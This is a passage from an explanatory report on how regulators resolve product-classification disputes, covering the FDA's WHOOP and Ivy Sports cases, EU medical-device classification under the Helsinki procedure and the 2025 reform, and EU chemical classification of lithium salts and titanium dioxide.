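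When the FDA closed the case in June, a company spokesperson said WHOOP's changes to the feature were "purely visual", according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*. In March, while the warning letter was still open, the company had raised $575 million at a valuation of $10.1 billion. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reported that after the case closed, chief executive Will Ahmed wrote that many experts had told WHOOP its only option was to remove the feature.

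The new guidance ended the dispute for WHOOP but left open whether the Cures Act excludes the feature from the definition of a device. If it does, the FDA cannot make the feature a device without a change in the law. If the feature is a device that the FDA has decided to leave alone, a future commissioner can reverse that decision, because the guidance does not bind the agency or anyone else.

It is still only partly clear how the FDA would classify other makers' products. The guidance does not cover colour-coded gauges, which the FDA had held against WHOOP, and the FDA's closing letter did not describe the changes that had satisfied it. In the guidance, the agency also still tells makers to consider whether it actively regulates products of the same type. It used that point against WHOOP in 2025, and it still regulates blood pressure monitors. According to the Congressional Research Service,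 the update also does not specifically address AI-enabled products, such as software that interprets a wearable's readings.

The FDA could settle things this way because it wanted to be more lenient and no one had a strong reason to sue. The agency has a harder time becoming stricter after it has let a product onto the market.

### Ivy Sports: can the FDA undo a clearance?

ReGen Biologics, a New Jersey company, made the Collagen Scaffold, a mesh of cow collagen that surgeons used to reinforce damaged knee cartilage. ReGen applied for premarket approval in 2004, then withdrew and tried the quicker 510(k) route. The FDA rejected its first two submissions. Four members of Congress from New Jersey wrote to the FDA commissioner, and company representatives met the commissioner and Daniel Schultz, the head of the device centre. Schultz told them they could submit again. FDA staff recommended rejecting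 the third submission too, but Schultz consulted an expert panel, which found the scaffold as safe and effective as its predicates. In December 2008 he cleared it in class II.

A few months later the Wall Street Journal reported that political pressure had skewed the review. An internal FDA investigation found many departures from normal procedure, though it did not conclude that these had compromised the review. A new team decided that the scaffold was not substantially equivalent to its predicates. A second expert panel considered it generally safe but had some concerns about how well it worked. In March 2011 the FDA rescinded the clearance. The scaffold returned to class III, ReGen had to take it off the market, and the company went bankrupt. Its successor, Ivy Sports Medicine, continued the lawsuit.

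The FDA argued that an agency with the power to decide also has the power to reconsider. It said it had only corrected its finding of substantial equivalence, and that the move to class III followed from that correction. Ivy replied that the FDA had skipped the procedure Congress wrote for changing a device's class, which required public notice and a chance to comment.

The appeals court sided with Ivy in September 2014 by two votes to one. Judge Kavanaugh (2014) wrote for the majority that taking away the clearance in practice reclassified the device. The FDA conceded that it could have used the statutory procedure, so it could not rely on an unwritten power to get the same result faster. The agency also argued that the tainted review justified an exception. Kavanaugh doubted that such an exception existed, and held that any such exception would require a clear legal or ethical violation,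 which the record did not show.

Judge Pillard dissented. The procedure covers changes made in the light of new information, and according to FindLaw's summary, Pillard thought it was not meant for a classification that had been wrong from the start. This is a serious objection, since an agency that discovers its own mistake may have no new facts about the device. The FDA can get around this by counting a fresh evaluation of old data as new information, as it does in its reclassification notices.

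The ruling came three and a half years after the scaffold left the market, too late to help ReGen. It makes clearances fairly secure for makers in general once granted, but it also means that a product may stay on sale to patients while the FDA goes through the longer procedure. The agency can still order a recall or ban a device if the danger is serious enough. Ordinary reclassifications have not been quick, although Kavanaugh thought the ruling would do little harm because the FDA could still reclassify a device "quickly and readily" with public comment.

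### Reclassification, step by step

In ReGen's time, the FDA had to issue a full regulation to reclassify a device type. In 2012 Congress let it use an administrative order, which avoids some of the formalities of rulemaking. The main steps are now:

1. The FDA decides to reconsider a device type, or an interested person petitions it to do so. Either way, there has to be new information about the type.
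2. The agency publishes a proposed order in the Federal Register. It must summarise the scientific evidence, including the benefits and risks of the devices.
3. A panel of outside experts discusses the change at a public meeting, which can take place before or after the proposal.
4. Anyone can send in comments, and the FDA has to consider them.
5. The agency publishes a final order with the new class and, for class II, the special controls.

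The FDA does not have to hold the panel meeting for device types that are in class III only because they were new. The old class applies until the final order takes effect. If the FDA is considering a lower class, makers must still meet the stricter rules in the meantime. If it is considering a higher class, patients continue to use products regulated under the lighter rules.

Moving a device to a higher class can take years. Surgical staplers for internal use were in class I, and makers could sell new models without a 510(k). Between 2011 and March 2018, the FDA received more than 41,000 reports of problems with these staplers and their staples, including 366 deaths. In April 2019 it proposed moving the staplers to class II, and the panel met the next month. The FDA issued the final order in October 2021, about two and a half years after the proposal. The COVID-19 pandemic began during that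 period.

The FDA also moved tanning lamps from class I to class II because of the risk of skin cancer. The panel discussed them in March 2010, the agency proposed the change in May 2013, and it issued the final order in June 2014. Most of these delays come from the agency's internal work, which has no binding deadline, and only a small part comes from the comment period.

### What happens after a move to a lower class

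Delay does harm when a device's class is too high. Rogers tried to measure this harm by comparing device types that the FDA had moved to a lower class with similar types that it had not moved, using text analysis to link patents, FDA submissions and injury reports to each type. If both groups had been developing in the same way before the move, a gap that opened afterwards would be the effect of the lower class. Rogers found gains in innovation, which were strongest among small and inexperienced firms.

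The comparison is weakest in its assumption that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path. The FDA does not choose device types at random. It may act when a technology has matured, or when companies are keen to enter the market and one of them files a petition. In either case, patents might have risen anyway.

A company can read the proposed order long before the final one and start developing a product early, so some of the effect may show up before the official date of the change. This could make the measured effect too small, while selection by the FDA could make it too large.

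The safety results are based on reports from hospitals and manufacturers, which do not report every injury, so a change in reporting can look like a change in safety. The fall in reports after devices moved to class I fits Rogers's argument about liability, but it would also fit a drop in the share of injuries reported. Rogers studied only moves to a lower class, so the results do not show how many injuries the FDA prevented by moving staplers to a higher one, or how much that move reduced innovation.

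## How do EU countries settle disagreements over a device's class?

In the United States, one agency classifies devices for the whole country, and a maker that disagrees appeals to that agency first. The EU has a single set of classification rules, in the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, but no single agency to apply them. Makers, private reviewers and the regulators of 27 countries sometimes disagree about how the rules apply to a given product.

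### The four classes

Article 51 of the Regulation divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III according to their intended purpose and inherent risks. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would amend the Regulation, describes the four levels of risk as low, low to medium, medium to high, and high. The maker works out the class first, using the rules in the Regulation's Annex VIII.

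A device's class determines whether anyone other than the maker checks it before it goes on sale. The maker of an ordinary class I device declares that it meets the rules. For class IIa and above, the maker can put the CE mark on the device only after a review by a notified body. National authorities oversee these bodies, but makers pay them. The Medical Device Regulation had very few notified bodies when it took effect in 2021, and 51 by December 2025. The early bottleneck is one reason the EU gave makers of older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply.

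The boundary between class I and class IIa therefore matters more than the other two class boundaries. A maker that wrongly puts its device in class I may never deal with a notified body, so the mistake stands until a competent authority notices it. For some AI systems, the EU AI Act similarly leaves authorities to find classification errors.

Software is often a borderline case. Under Rule 11 of Annex VIII, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class III if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that fits none of the rule's descriptions is class I. Two nearly identical programs could fall into different classes because only one of the companies selling them tells doctors to use the output when choosing a treatment.

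### When a maker and its notified body disagree

Suppose a Danish company puts its software in class IIa and its German notified body thinks it belongs in class IIb. Under Article 51(2), the competent authority of the country where the maker is based, here Denmark, decides the dispute. Because the notified body is in another country, the Danish authority must first consult the German authority that designated it. The Danish authority then reports its decision to the Commission and to the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), where the national authorities meet and which the Commission chairs. If the maker is based outside the EU, the authority of the country where its authorised representative has its office decides.

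Article 51(2) sets no deadline for the authority's decision, whereas an FDA supervisor normally has 45 days to answer an appeal. If the device is new, the maker can't sell it without a certificate, so the maker loses sales when the authority is slow, while the notified body is barely affected. The authority has to supply its decision on request but doesn't have to publish it, which makes it hard for other companies to learn from earlier disputes.

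The provision also covers only open disagreements. If a maker and its notified body agree on a class that is too low, neither has any reason to refer the case. The maker is unlikely to complain about a low class, and it pays the notified body.

The Commission has wider powers. At a member state's request or on its own initiative, it can settle arguments about what the rules mean by deciding how Annex VIII applies to a device or group of devices. It can also override those rules and move devices to a different class if new scientific evidence or safety reports justify this on public health grounds. In both cases it must consult the MDCG and then adopt an implementing act, a binding measure that representatives of the member states vote on. This is a heavy procedure for a single cream or app, and national regulators have a lighter one for routine cases.

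### The Helsinki procedure

In October 2002, European device regulators met in Helsinki and agreed how to consult one another about borderline products. The current version of the procedure is the MDCG's *Helsinki Procedure 2021* (2021). It is meant to produce entries for the Manual on Borderline and Classification, where the regulators publish their common views.

Only a competent authority can start the procedure. A maker or trade association that wants an EU-wide view has to ask an authority to seek one. The authority first tries to settle the question alone, using the text of the law, precedents and guidance. MDCG says this resolves most cases quickly and easily.

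If that fails, the authority sends an enquiry to all the others on a standard form. The authority describes the device and the maker's intended purpose for it, gives its own opinion and any opinion from the maker or notified body, and proposes an answer. It removes names from any attached documents, such as the instructions for use, because the other authorities are not supposed to know who made the device. This should reduce favouritism towards national companies, although it probably works less well for a product that is the only one of its kind.

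When most authorities agree, the procedure follows this timetable:

| Step | Time allowed |
| --- | --- |
| The other authorities reply to the enquiry | 1 month |
| The initiating authority summarises the replies and drafts a Manual entry | 1 month |
| Authorities and stakeholders comment on the draft | 1 month |
| The initiating authority revises it | 2 weeks |
| The initiating authority and the Commission agree on the text | 2 weeks |
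| The initiating authority sends out the text for a vote | 1 week |
| The authorities vote | 2 weeks |
| The initiating authority reports the result | 1 week |
| The authorities send final comments on wording | 2 weeks |

This adds up to about five months and two weeks. If the Commission agrees with the entry, it then publishes it in the Manual. The procedure commits the Commission to updating the Manual every three months, but new cases have typically appeared once a year, in September, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. A case that just misses one edition could therefore wait almost a year to be published, which is longer than the authorities took to settle it.

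The authorities have to reach 75% agreement twice, under slightly different rules. After the first round of replies, a majority view exists if more than 75% of the authorities that gave an opinion agree. If 12 gave an opinion, ten have to agree, because nine is exactly 75%. In the formal vote, exactly 75% is enough, so nine votes out of 12 would pass the proposal.

An authority that abstains or doesn't respond counts as agreeing with the majority. Suppose eight authorities vote in favour, four vote against and 15 don't respond. The proposal has 67% of the votes cast, but 85% if the 15 are counted with the majority. The 2021 text doesn't make clear which figure counts. If it's the 85%, a few interested countries could settle a question for everyone.

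If the authority that started a case takes no action for more than three months and doesn't ask for an extension, the case is closed and archived. A maker that had asked for an EU-wide opinion would then have no answer, and it can't revive the case itself under the procedure. There is also no rule on whether the product can stay on sale during the enquiry, so that depends on what its home authority and other national authorities decide.

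### What happens in a deadlock

If the first replies show no majority, the initiating authority circulates a summary without a draft entry. Authorities and stakeholders then have two months to send more information, and the initiating authority has another month to compile the arguments. The Commission then puts the case on the agenda of the next meeting open only to the authorities, who must receive the papers at least a month beforehand.

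An agreement at the meeting leads to a new draft, a short consultation on its wording and a vote. If everyone uses the full time allowed, this route takes about nine and a half months before publication, even with a meeting as soon as the papers are ready.

If the meeting fails or the authorities vote twice without reaching 75%, they have to choose a next step. They can look for more evidence, set up a task force, or have the Commission request an opinion from the EU's medicines, chemicals or food safety agency. The procedure pauses while they wait for an opinion. The authorities then discuss the case once more. If they still disagree, the procedure doesn't provide for a decision, so a country that needs one has to ask the Commission to use its formal powers.

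A Manual entry isn't legally binding, even when the vote is unanimous. Mason Hayes & Curran still strongly recommend that makers read the Manual and call it a vital tool for justifying a classification. A maker can argue against an entry, but would have to persuade an authority that probably voted for it.

### A cream and a bag of blood

The fourth version of the Manual, from September 2025, covers a cream that contains menthol and capsaicinoids, the substances that make chillies hot. The maker said the cream was meant to relieve muscle and joint pain through cooling and warming. Menthol cools the skin and relieves pain, and the chilli extract warms the area.

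As in the United States, a product can't be a device if it works mainly as a drug does, which in EU terms means by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic action. The authorities concluded that the cream was not a device because its main effect was pharmacological. The maker intended it to relieve pain, and its ingredients do that mostly by acting on the body's own processes, even though the words "cooling" and "warming" suggest something like an ice pack or a hot-water bottle.

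The other case concerns solutions that blood banks add to red blood cells to make them keep longer. These contain adenine, which can also act pharmacologically or metabolically. The authorities nevertheless accepted that the solution was a device, because its purpose is to preserve blood cells and adenine supports that purpose. Under Rule 14 of Annex VIII, such a supporting medicinal substance puts a device in class III, which has the strictest device requirements.

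Both products contain a substance that can act like a drug. The authorities reached different results because they first asked what each product was for, and then how much of that purpose depended on the drug-like action. A maker has some control over the first answer because it writes the statement of intended purpose, but much less over the second, which depends mostly on chemistry and biology. Wording mattered more in WHOOP's case because a blood pressure estimate can serve either wellness or medicine with the sensor working the same way.

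A product's classification as a device or a medicine also affects how its safety is monitored after it goes on sale. The European Association of Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026) gives the example of tiny radioactive spheres that doctors implant to irradiate a tumour from close by. Europe treats them as devices, so some of the safety monitoring for medicines doesn't apply to them. The EANM accepts that device status can be appropriate here but wants authorities to look more closely at such cases.

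Reading the device rules too broadly could also undermine access to treatments based on human blood, tissues and cells, a committee of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU, has warned, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. The two warnings are compatible because a product can lose some useful monitoring when it becomes a device, and a treatment made from human cells can become harder to supply under requirements written for manufactured goods.

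### How much countries diverge

Because the entries are not binding and each country has its own authority, the same product can have a different status in two countries. One regulator may treat a cream as a medicine while another country's regulator allows it to be sold as a device. This can happen without either regulator ignoring a binding EU decision, because the Commission may not have made one. The maker then has to meet two sets of legal requirements for the same product.

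The Commission evaluated the device rules in 2024 and 2025. It found that different readings of Annex VIII had led to different classes, particularly for borderline products and software, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Planned EU medtech changes and codified Helsinki procedure support consistent qualification* (2026). Some rules had also pushed certain types of device into a higher class than lawmakers intended. In its own summary, the Commission says more generally that national authorities and notified bodies don't apply the law consistently enough, and that the existing ways of coordinating them are not efficient or effective enough.

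These findings show that divergence is a real problem, but not how common it is. A useful measure would be the share of products that two notified bodies, given the same file, put in different classes. Without such a measure, nobody can say whether software makers face conflicting answers routinely or only in a few well-known cases. Published Manual entries are a poor substitute because they include only cases that an authority chose to circulate and managed to finish.

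The Commission also heard mostly from companies. Of the 427 valid submissions on its reform plans, 199 came from businesses, 61 from business associations and one from a consumer organisation. The consultation therefore provides more evidence about devices placed in too high a class than about those placed in too low a class. The evaluation found that the current rules had brought safer devices and more openness, but that their costs were often disproportionate.

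### The December 2025 reform

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed adding a version of the Helsinki procedure to the Regulation. Three new articles would cover different situations, and Osborne Clarke explained how each would work.

Article 4a would cover products that may or may not be devices. A maker, developer, notified body, competent authority or the Commission could ask an expert panel for an opinion. These panels already advise on some high-risk devices. A requester that considers the product a device would also have to propose a class. The panel would have to answer "without undue delay", but would have no fixed deadline. Member states could then ask the Commission for a binding decision, which could also settle the class.

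Under the Helsinki procedure, a maker now has to persuade an authority to take up its case. Article 4a would let it go straight to the panel, even before it has put a CE mark on the product. The panel's opinion wouldn't always bind the maker or its notified body, but authorities would have to take it into account.

Article 51a would replace the bare rule on disputes between makers and notified bodies with a timetable. Either side could refer the dispute to the maker's home authority. In the Danish example, the procedure would run as follows:

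1. The Danish authority prepares a draft decision and consults the other member states on it within 30 days.
2. If no country raises a substantiated disagreement, the authority adopts its decision within 90 days of the referral.
3. If a country does raise one, the case goes to an expert panel, which has 30 days to give an opinion on the class.
4. The Danish authority then makes the decision and notifies the other countries and the Commission.

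Article 51b would apply the same steps to a device that already carries the CE mark, if a competent authority thinks its class is wrong. This would cover cases where a maker and its notified body have agreed on a class that is too low, but an authority would still have to notice the device. With about 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe, authorities can examine only a small share of classifications, and a maker's class I declaration may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

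The home authority would still make the final decision in these disputes, but the other countries could object beforehand. Today they may learn of a decision only after it has been made. The authorities would also have to publish the results of their coordination, including decisions and expert opinions on classification, with confidential details removed. Osborne Clarke expect the published material to become something like case law. That would make classes easier to predict, though a maker with an unusual product might find it harder to argue that an earlier case doesn't apply.

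The proposal would change some of the classification rules as well as the procedure. Certain implant accessories could move to a lower class, as could some software whose output is less directly linked to critical patient outcomes. The Commission would gain the power to amend Annex VIII in response to scientific progress or international developments, without a new law from Parliament and the member states. The effect on software would depend largely on how the Commission and the MDCG later explain the change. A new boundary would end some current disputes and probably start others, since "less directly linked" is open to interpretation.

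### Objections and progress

National governments broadly support better coordination but have doubts about parts of the proposed system. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (June 2026), a progress report on the negotiations, recorded that several countries wanted simpler procedures to avoid bottlenecks at EU level. Some found the mechanism for disputes between makers and notified bodies "challenging as currently envisaged". Governments also wanted clearer conditions for using the expert panels, and several stressed that regulatory decisions were a matter for national authorities.

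The worry about bottlenecks seems justified. Under the Helsinki procedure, a few dissenting authorities can't block a view that more than three-quarters of the others share, whereas under Article 51a, one country with a substantiated disagreement could send a case to a panel. Panels would also receive Article 4a requests from makers and applications for special treatment of breakthrough devices and devices for rare conditions. If many makers asked for opinions, a panel might have trouble answering each dispute within 30 days. A strict test for what counts as "substantiated" would limit the number of disputes sent to panels, but it could also prevent a country with good reason to worry and little time to collect evidence from getting a panel's opinion.

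In its response, Team-NB (2026), the association of notified bodies, discussed standing expert panels for borderline and classification questions and asked for more exchange between the panels and notified bodies. A standing panel could build up experience and answer similar questions consistently, but it would cost money even when there were few cases. The Commission already expects to need extra EU funding for coordination among the national authorities, at least at first.

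The Commission estimates that the measures it could quantify across the whole reform would save more than €3 billion a year. It didn't carry out a full impact assessment, arguing that it was simplifying the rules without changing their aims. That reason is weak where a simplification lowers a device's class, because the saving comes partly from dropping checks, and somebody has to judge how many faults those checks would have caught.

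The Council adopted its common position on 8 December 2026, according to *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations. The association welcomed some of the progress but warned that fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI would leave gaps. Instead of a general reduction, it proposed lighter and cheaper checks for makers with a proven record of quality. Its members have a financial interest in testing, but the proposal would at least tie the number of checks to evidence about the maker.

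Parliament's public health committee has approved amendments that largely keep the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council's June report gave early 2027 as the date for Parliament's vote on its position. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a final text. Until the new rules take effect, the Danish maker would still be waiting for a decision under an article that sets no deadline.

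## How are disputed chemicals classified in the EU?

Suppliers of chemicals in the EU have to report their classifications to a shared inventory, which gives a rough indication of how often they disagree. Nobody knows how often two European notified bodies would put the same medical device in different classes. The European Commission can also give a chemical a classification that every supplier must use, whereas the Helsinki procedure for devices ends in a non-binding view. The Commission's process takes years, and the courts can overturn the result. For example, France proposed a classification for the white pigment titanium dioxide in 2016, and a final judgment in 2025 left it with no binding classification.

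### Hazard and risk

The EU's CLP Regulation, a 2008 law on the classification, labelling and packaging of chemicals, sorts substances by hazard, meaning the harm they can do. Risk also depends on how much of a substance reaches people. Strong acid in a sealed tank is a serious hazard but poses little risk as long as the tank holds.

For cancer, the categories reflect the strength of the evidence, not the potency of the substance. Category 1A is for known human carcinogens, 1B for presumed ones and 2 for suspected ones. The supplier must put the matching warning on the label, and other laws attach further duties to the category. In evidence to the British Parliament in March 2026, the charity CHEM Trust put the number of linked British laws at about 19. They include rules on toys, cosmetics and exposure at work.

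Real exposure counts for little at this stage, as a dispute over lithium shows. In 2019 the French health and safety agency, Anses, proposed classifying three lithium salts as toxic to reproduction. Much of the evidence concerned lithium carbonate, which some patients take as a long-term medicine. Critics argued that industrial products would release far less lithium than this treatment delivers. According to a committee document from ECHA, the European Chemicals Agency, Anses replied that it had not taken the use of the chemical into account. That reply fully answers the objection in a system that classifies chemicals by hazard rather than exposure. The critics could raise exposure again if an authority proposed to restrict a particular use.

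Classifying by hazard suits suppliers that don't know how their customers will use a chemical, because the classification doesn't depend on the use. Tests of what an AI model can do likewise don't depend on who will use it. The drawback of hazard classification is that some labels warn of harm that is very unlikely in practice.

### When suppliers disagree

Suppliers classify most substances themselves. Manufacturers and importers notify ECHA of the classification, and must give a reason if they think a substance needs no classification. When several companies notify the same substance differently, Article 41 of the Regulation requires them to "make every effort to come to an agreed entry". It doesn't specify who decides if they can't agree. In January 2013 ECHA opened an online discussion room for each substance, where competitors could compare their reasoning under aliases.

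By March 2013 the inventory held 5.8 million notifications for 122,000 substances, an average of nearly 50 each. Atlason (2013) told ECHA's stakeholders in *Classification and Labelling Inventory* that companies had notified different classifications for about a quarter of the substances. The share must be at least that high among substances with several notifiers, because those with only one can't have conflicting classifications.

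Some of these differences aren't disputes. Two companies may both be right if their versions of a substance contain different impurities, or if one sells it as a powder and the other as a solid block. Atlason also listed unequal access to data, disagreements about what the data mean, and errors such as a missing label element. *C&L Inventory*, a guide from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, explains that software merges identical notifications without anyone at ECHA checking them, so a clerical error can appear as a separate classification.

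The spread of classifications seems to have grown since the 2013 figure. *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), says that the inventory now contains many different classifications for most substances, and advises users not to expect the inventory to show why they differ. A better figure would separate real disagreement from differences caused by impurities and typing mistakes, but ECHA would have to examine the evidence behind each notification to produce one.

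When the Commission proposed revising the CLP Regulation, it wanted companies to justify any departure from the most severe classification in the inventory. According to a document from the Council of the European Union, the inventory holds no studies, so a company can defend its own classification but usually can't tell why a competitor reached a stricter one. The proposal would put some pressure on the company with the mildest label, but it could also reward a competitor that had classified too severely by mistake.

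### The route to a binding classification

For the most serious hazards, such as cancer and harm to reproduction, authorities can replace the suppliers' own judgements with a harmonised classification. According to ECHA's description of its procedure, both member states and companies can propose one. The main steps are:

1. A national authority or a company sends ECHA a dossier with the evidence and a proposed classification.
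2. ECHA publishes the dossier and invites comments.
3. The Committee for Risk Assessment, a panel of scientists whom the member states nominate, gives an opinion. Despite the committee's name, its task here is to judge the hazard.
4. The Commission drafts a regulation, consults on it and adopts it. Parliament and the Council can object before it takes effect.
5. Suppliers get a transition period in which to change their labels and safety documents.

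The committee has 18 months from receiving the proposal, according to the text of *Article 37* on REACH Online. The Commission only has to act without undue delay. The EEB, a network of environmental groups, asked lawmakers to give the Commission a fixed time limit too (EEB, 2024).

A fixed deadline may not prevent delay. The revised Regulation gave the Commission until 11 June 2026 to transfer to the binding list certain substances that authorities had already identified as hazardous under other EU laws. Keller and Heckman's *Inclusion of Over a Hundred Endocrine Disruptors and PBT/vPvB Substances*, a law firm's note, reports that the Commission missed the date. Transferring existing findings left much less science to dispute than a new case would.

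If a hazard already has an entry, a company can't send ECHA a proposal to change it, but a company with new information can submit one to the authority of a member state where the substance is on sale. Changes to entries are fairly common. According to the Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025), a draft regulation in September 2025 would add 38 classifications and modify ten existing ones. The committee had published the underlying opinions in 2024, so more than eight months passed between each opinion and the draft.

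Lithium has taken much longer. The committee backed the French proposal in 2021, two years after Anses made it. In *Minority opinion regarding the classification of lithium hydroxide as Repr cat 1* (Santonen, 2021), one member argued that the evidence on lithium carbonate might not apply to lithium hydroxide, because the hydroxide is so corrosive that a person might not be able to take in enough lithium to harm reproduction. The majority had the same data and accepted that the carbonate evidence applied.

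The Commission then asked the committee to look again. In March 2024 the committee unanimously reaffirmed its view of all three salts, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA* (2024). The case returned to the Commission nearly five years after the proposal.

### Titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide makes paint, plastics, paper and toys white. In May 2016 Anses proposed classifying it as a presumed human carcinogen by inhalation, category 1B. In September 2017 the committee recommended by consensus a milder classification, category 2, for suspected carcinogens. The Commission followed the committee and limited the entry to powders in which at least 1% of the particles are 10 micrometres or less across, small enough to reach deep into the lungs.

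Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued. Five countries, ECHA, Parliament and the Council intervened on the Commission's side, and chemical and paint trade associations supported the companies. The General Court of the European Union annulled the classification in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022). France and the Commission appealed, and lost in August 2025.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
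| --- | --- | --- |
| French proposal to committee opinion | May 2016 to September 2017 | 16 months |
| Committee opinion to published regulation | September 2017 to February 2020 | 29 months |
| Published regulation to first judgment | February 2020 to November 2022 | 33 months |
| First judgment to final judgment | November 2022 to August 2025 | 32 months |

The committee met its 18-month limit. The Commission had no fixed limit and took almost twice as long as the committee. The transition period overlapped with the lawsuit and ended on 1 October 2021, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The new label therefore became compulsory more than five years after the French proposal.

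### How much space does a particle take up?

The scientific argument in court depended on one calculation. The committee had relied heavily on the Heinrich study, in which rats that inhaled titanium dioxide developed lung tumours. Lung cells called macrophages swallow dust particles and clear them away. If the rats had inhaled more dust than the macrophages could clear, the excess dust might have caused the tumours, and the study would be poor evidence about titanium dioxide itself.

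To check for this, the committee used a method known as the Morrow calculation, which compares the volume of dust with the capacity of the macrophages. The researchers knew the mass of the dust, so the committee had to convert it:

volume = mass ÷ density.

Solid titanium dioxide weighs about 4 grams per cubic centimetre. At that density, 10 milligrams of dust takes up 2.5 cubic millimetres. But very small particles tend to clump together, with gaps between them, and a loose clump is less dense than a solid grain. If the clumps weighed 2 grams per cubic centimetre, the same 10 milligrams would fill 5 cubic millimetres and put twice the load on the macrophages. (The 2 grams is only an illustration.)

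The committee used the density of single, solid particles and found the overload acceptable. The companies argued that the committee had ignored the clumping and so underestimated the load. The General Court agreed and found a manifest error, a clear mistake that lets EU judges overturn a scientific assessment.

On appeal, Advocate General Ćapeta, an adviser to the Court of Justice, recommended reversing that ruling. She pointed out that the committee had known about the clumping. In her view, the General Court had simply disagreed with the scientists' choice of density, and a poor explanation for that choice didn't prove that they had overlooked anything. *Titanium Dioxide* (Kila, 2025) quotes her remark that courts "are not scientists and cannot become scientists".

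According to its press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), the Court of Justice accepted half of this, finding that the General Court had exceeded its powers by deciding for itself whether the density value was right. But it upheld the annulment because the committee had failed to take all the relevant factors into account. The committee's opinion didn't show that it had considered the clumping when it chose the value. The judges added that scientific uncertainty didn't excuse the committee from doing so.

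Press accounts have blurred this point. The University of Technology Sydney's *Court rulings increasingly demand scientific certainty but that's not always possible* (2025) says the courts found that regulators had used an incorrect density. That fairly describes the first judgment, but the final one left the correct density open. It required the scientists to show their reasoning, which is much less demanding than requiring certainty.

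### An "intrinsic property"

The companies' second argument, which could affect many more substances, concerned the phrase "intrinsic property". The CLP Regulation classifies a substance as a carcinogen if it has the "intrinsic property" to cause cancer, but doesn't define the phrase. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022), the committee itself had concluded that titanium dioxide lacked this property "in the classical sense". It recommended the classification anyway, because of what the particles do in the lung.

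In a note to its listing, the Commission said that the hazard arises when people inhale enough dust to impair the lungs' ability to clear it. The General Court read "intrinsic" literally, as describing properties that a substance has in itself. It held that the harm came from the amount of dust in the lungs, and that other poorly soluble dusts of low toxicity have the same effect.

Ćapeta wanted a broader reading that covered hazards arising from a substance's form or physical state. People can inhale a powder but not a solid block, and a law meant to protect health would have a strange gap if it couldn't address that difference. Her point about quantity is also strong, because a hazard classification isn't supposed to depend on how much of a substance people encounter, and many poisons do nothing in small amounts.

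The General Court's observation about other dusts is harder to answer. If any fine, insoluble dust can have this effect, a warning on titanium dioxide alone singles out one of many such dusts. A classification covering all fine, insoluble dusts might fit the science better, but the CLP Regulation classifies substances one at a time.

The Court of Justice did not rule on the intrinsic-property argument because it had already upheld the annulment on the density question. It has therefore neither approved nor rejected the lower court's literal reading. Anyone who proposes to classify another dust on similar grounds cannot be sure whether the Court of Justice would uphold that reading.

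### The rules during the lawsuit

The classification applied until the case ended. According to the National Law Review's *France Appeals European General Court Decision Annulling the Harmonized Classification and Labeling* (2023), France said in February 2023 that its appeal suspended the first judgment. Appeals to the Court of Justice normally do not suspend a judgment, but the Court's statute makes an exception when the General Court annuls a regulation. Suppliers therefore had to use the cancer warning for almost four years, including 32 months after the General Court annulled the classification.

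Like WHOOP, the pigment makers kept selling during the dispute, but under the stricter rules. This arrangement protects workers if the authority is right. It also gives companies a reason to go to court early, but gives the authority little reason to hurry. A maker that wins loses much less during the dispute than a De Novo applicant does while waiting.

ECHA removed the titanium dioxide entry from its website on 25 August 2025. *The European Chemicals Agency removes the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide* (2025), a notice from the Czech producer Precheza, cites legal advice to the industry that the annulment applies from the date the Commission adopted the regulation in 2019. Companies may therefore never have had a legal duty to use the labels they had already paid for.

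Clearing up the legal text took longer. In October, the compliance software company Lisam (2025) noted that the law still contained the special warning phrases for mixtures containing titanium dioxide. On 10 December, the *Notice concerning the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide as Carcinogenic Category 2* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) listed the annulled entry, notes and annexes.

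### A sound check or a slow one?

EU judges say they don't replace the scientists' assessment with their own, but only check whether the authority considered everything relevant. Much depended on that check in the titanium dioxide case. To call clumping a relevant factor, the judges first had to accept that it changes the volume of the dust, which is itself a scientific judgment. But that judgment was simple, and they could leave the harder question of how large the effect is to the committee.

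The Court also held that one weak step was enough to invalidate the whole classification. Ćapeta had objected to treating a single study as decisive, because the Regulation requires scientists to weigh all the evidence together. The Court answered that scientists may give some evidence more weight, and that the committee, by its own wording, had made the Morrow calculation decisive for accepting the Heinrich study. A committee that wants its opinion upheld in court now has good reason to say whether its conclusion would hold without its main study.

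Kila, whose law firm welcomed the judgment as a win for industry, argues that Ćapeta's approach would have reduced judicial review to a formality. Ćapeta would have allowed annulment if the Commission's choice was scientifically impossible, which Kila doubts anyone could prove. In *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, the campaign group foodwatch calls the outcome a setback for public health and accuses the industry of refusing to give the authorities adequate information about the pigment's smallest particles. The judgment doesn't settle whether that accusation is true, but if it is, companies won partly because the committee had not dealt properly with a question on which they had withheld data.

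The litigation exposed a real gap in the committee's reasoning, but it was slow and expensive, and the committee could perhaps have supplied the missing explanation in a few pages. Companies can't appeal against the committee's opinion itself, only against the regulation the Commission later adopts. Before adopting a regulation, the Commission can send the opinion back to the committee, as it did with lithium. If it had asked the committee about clumping in 2018, the courts might have had nothing to correct, or the committee might have changed its mind.

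After nine years, there is still no official answer on whether inhaled titanium dioxide powder causes cancer in people. The judgment doesn't prevent a new proposal with a better explanation, but whoever submits it would have to restart from the first step and would still face the argument over intrinsic properties.

### Where Britain went its own way

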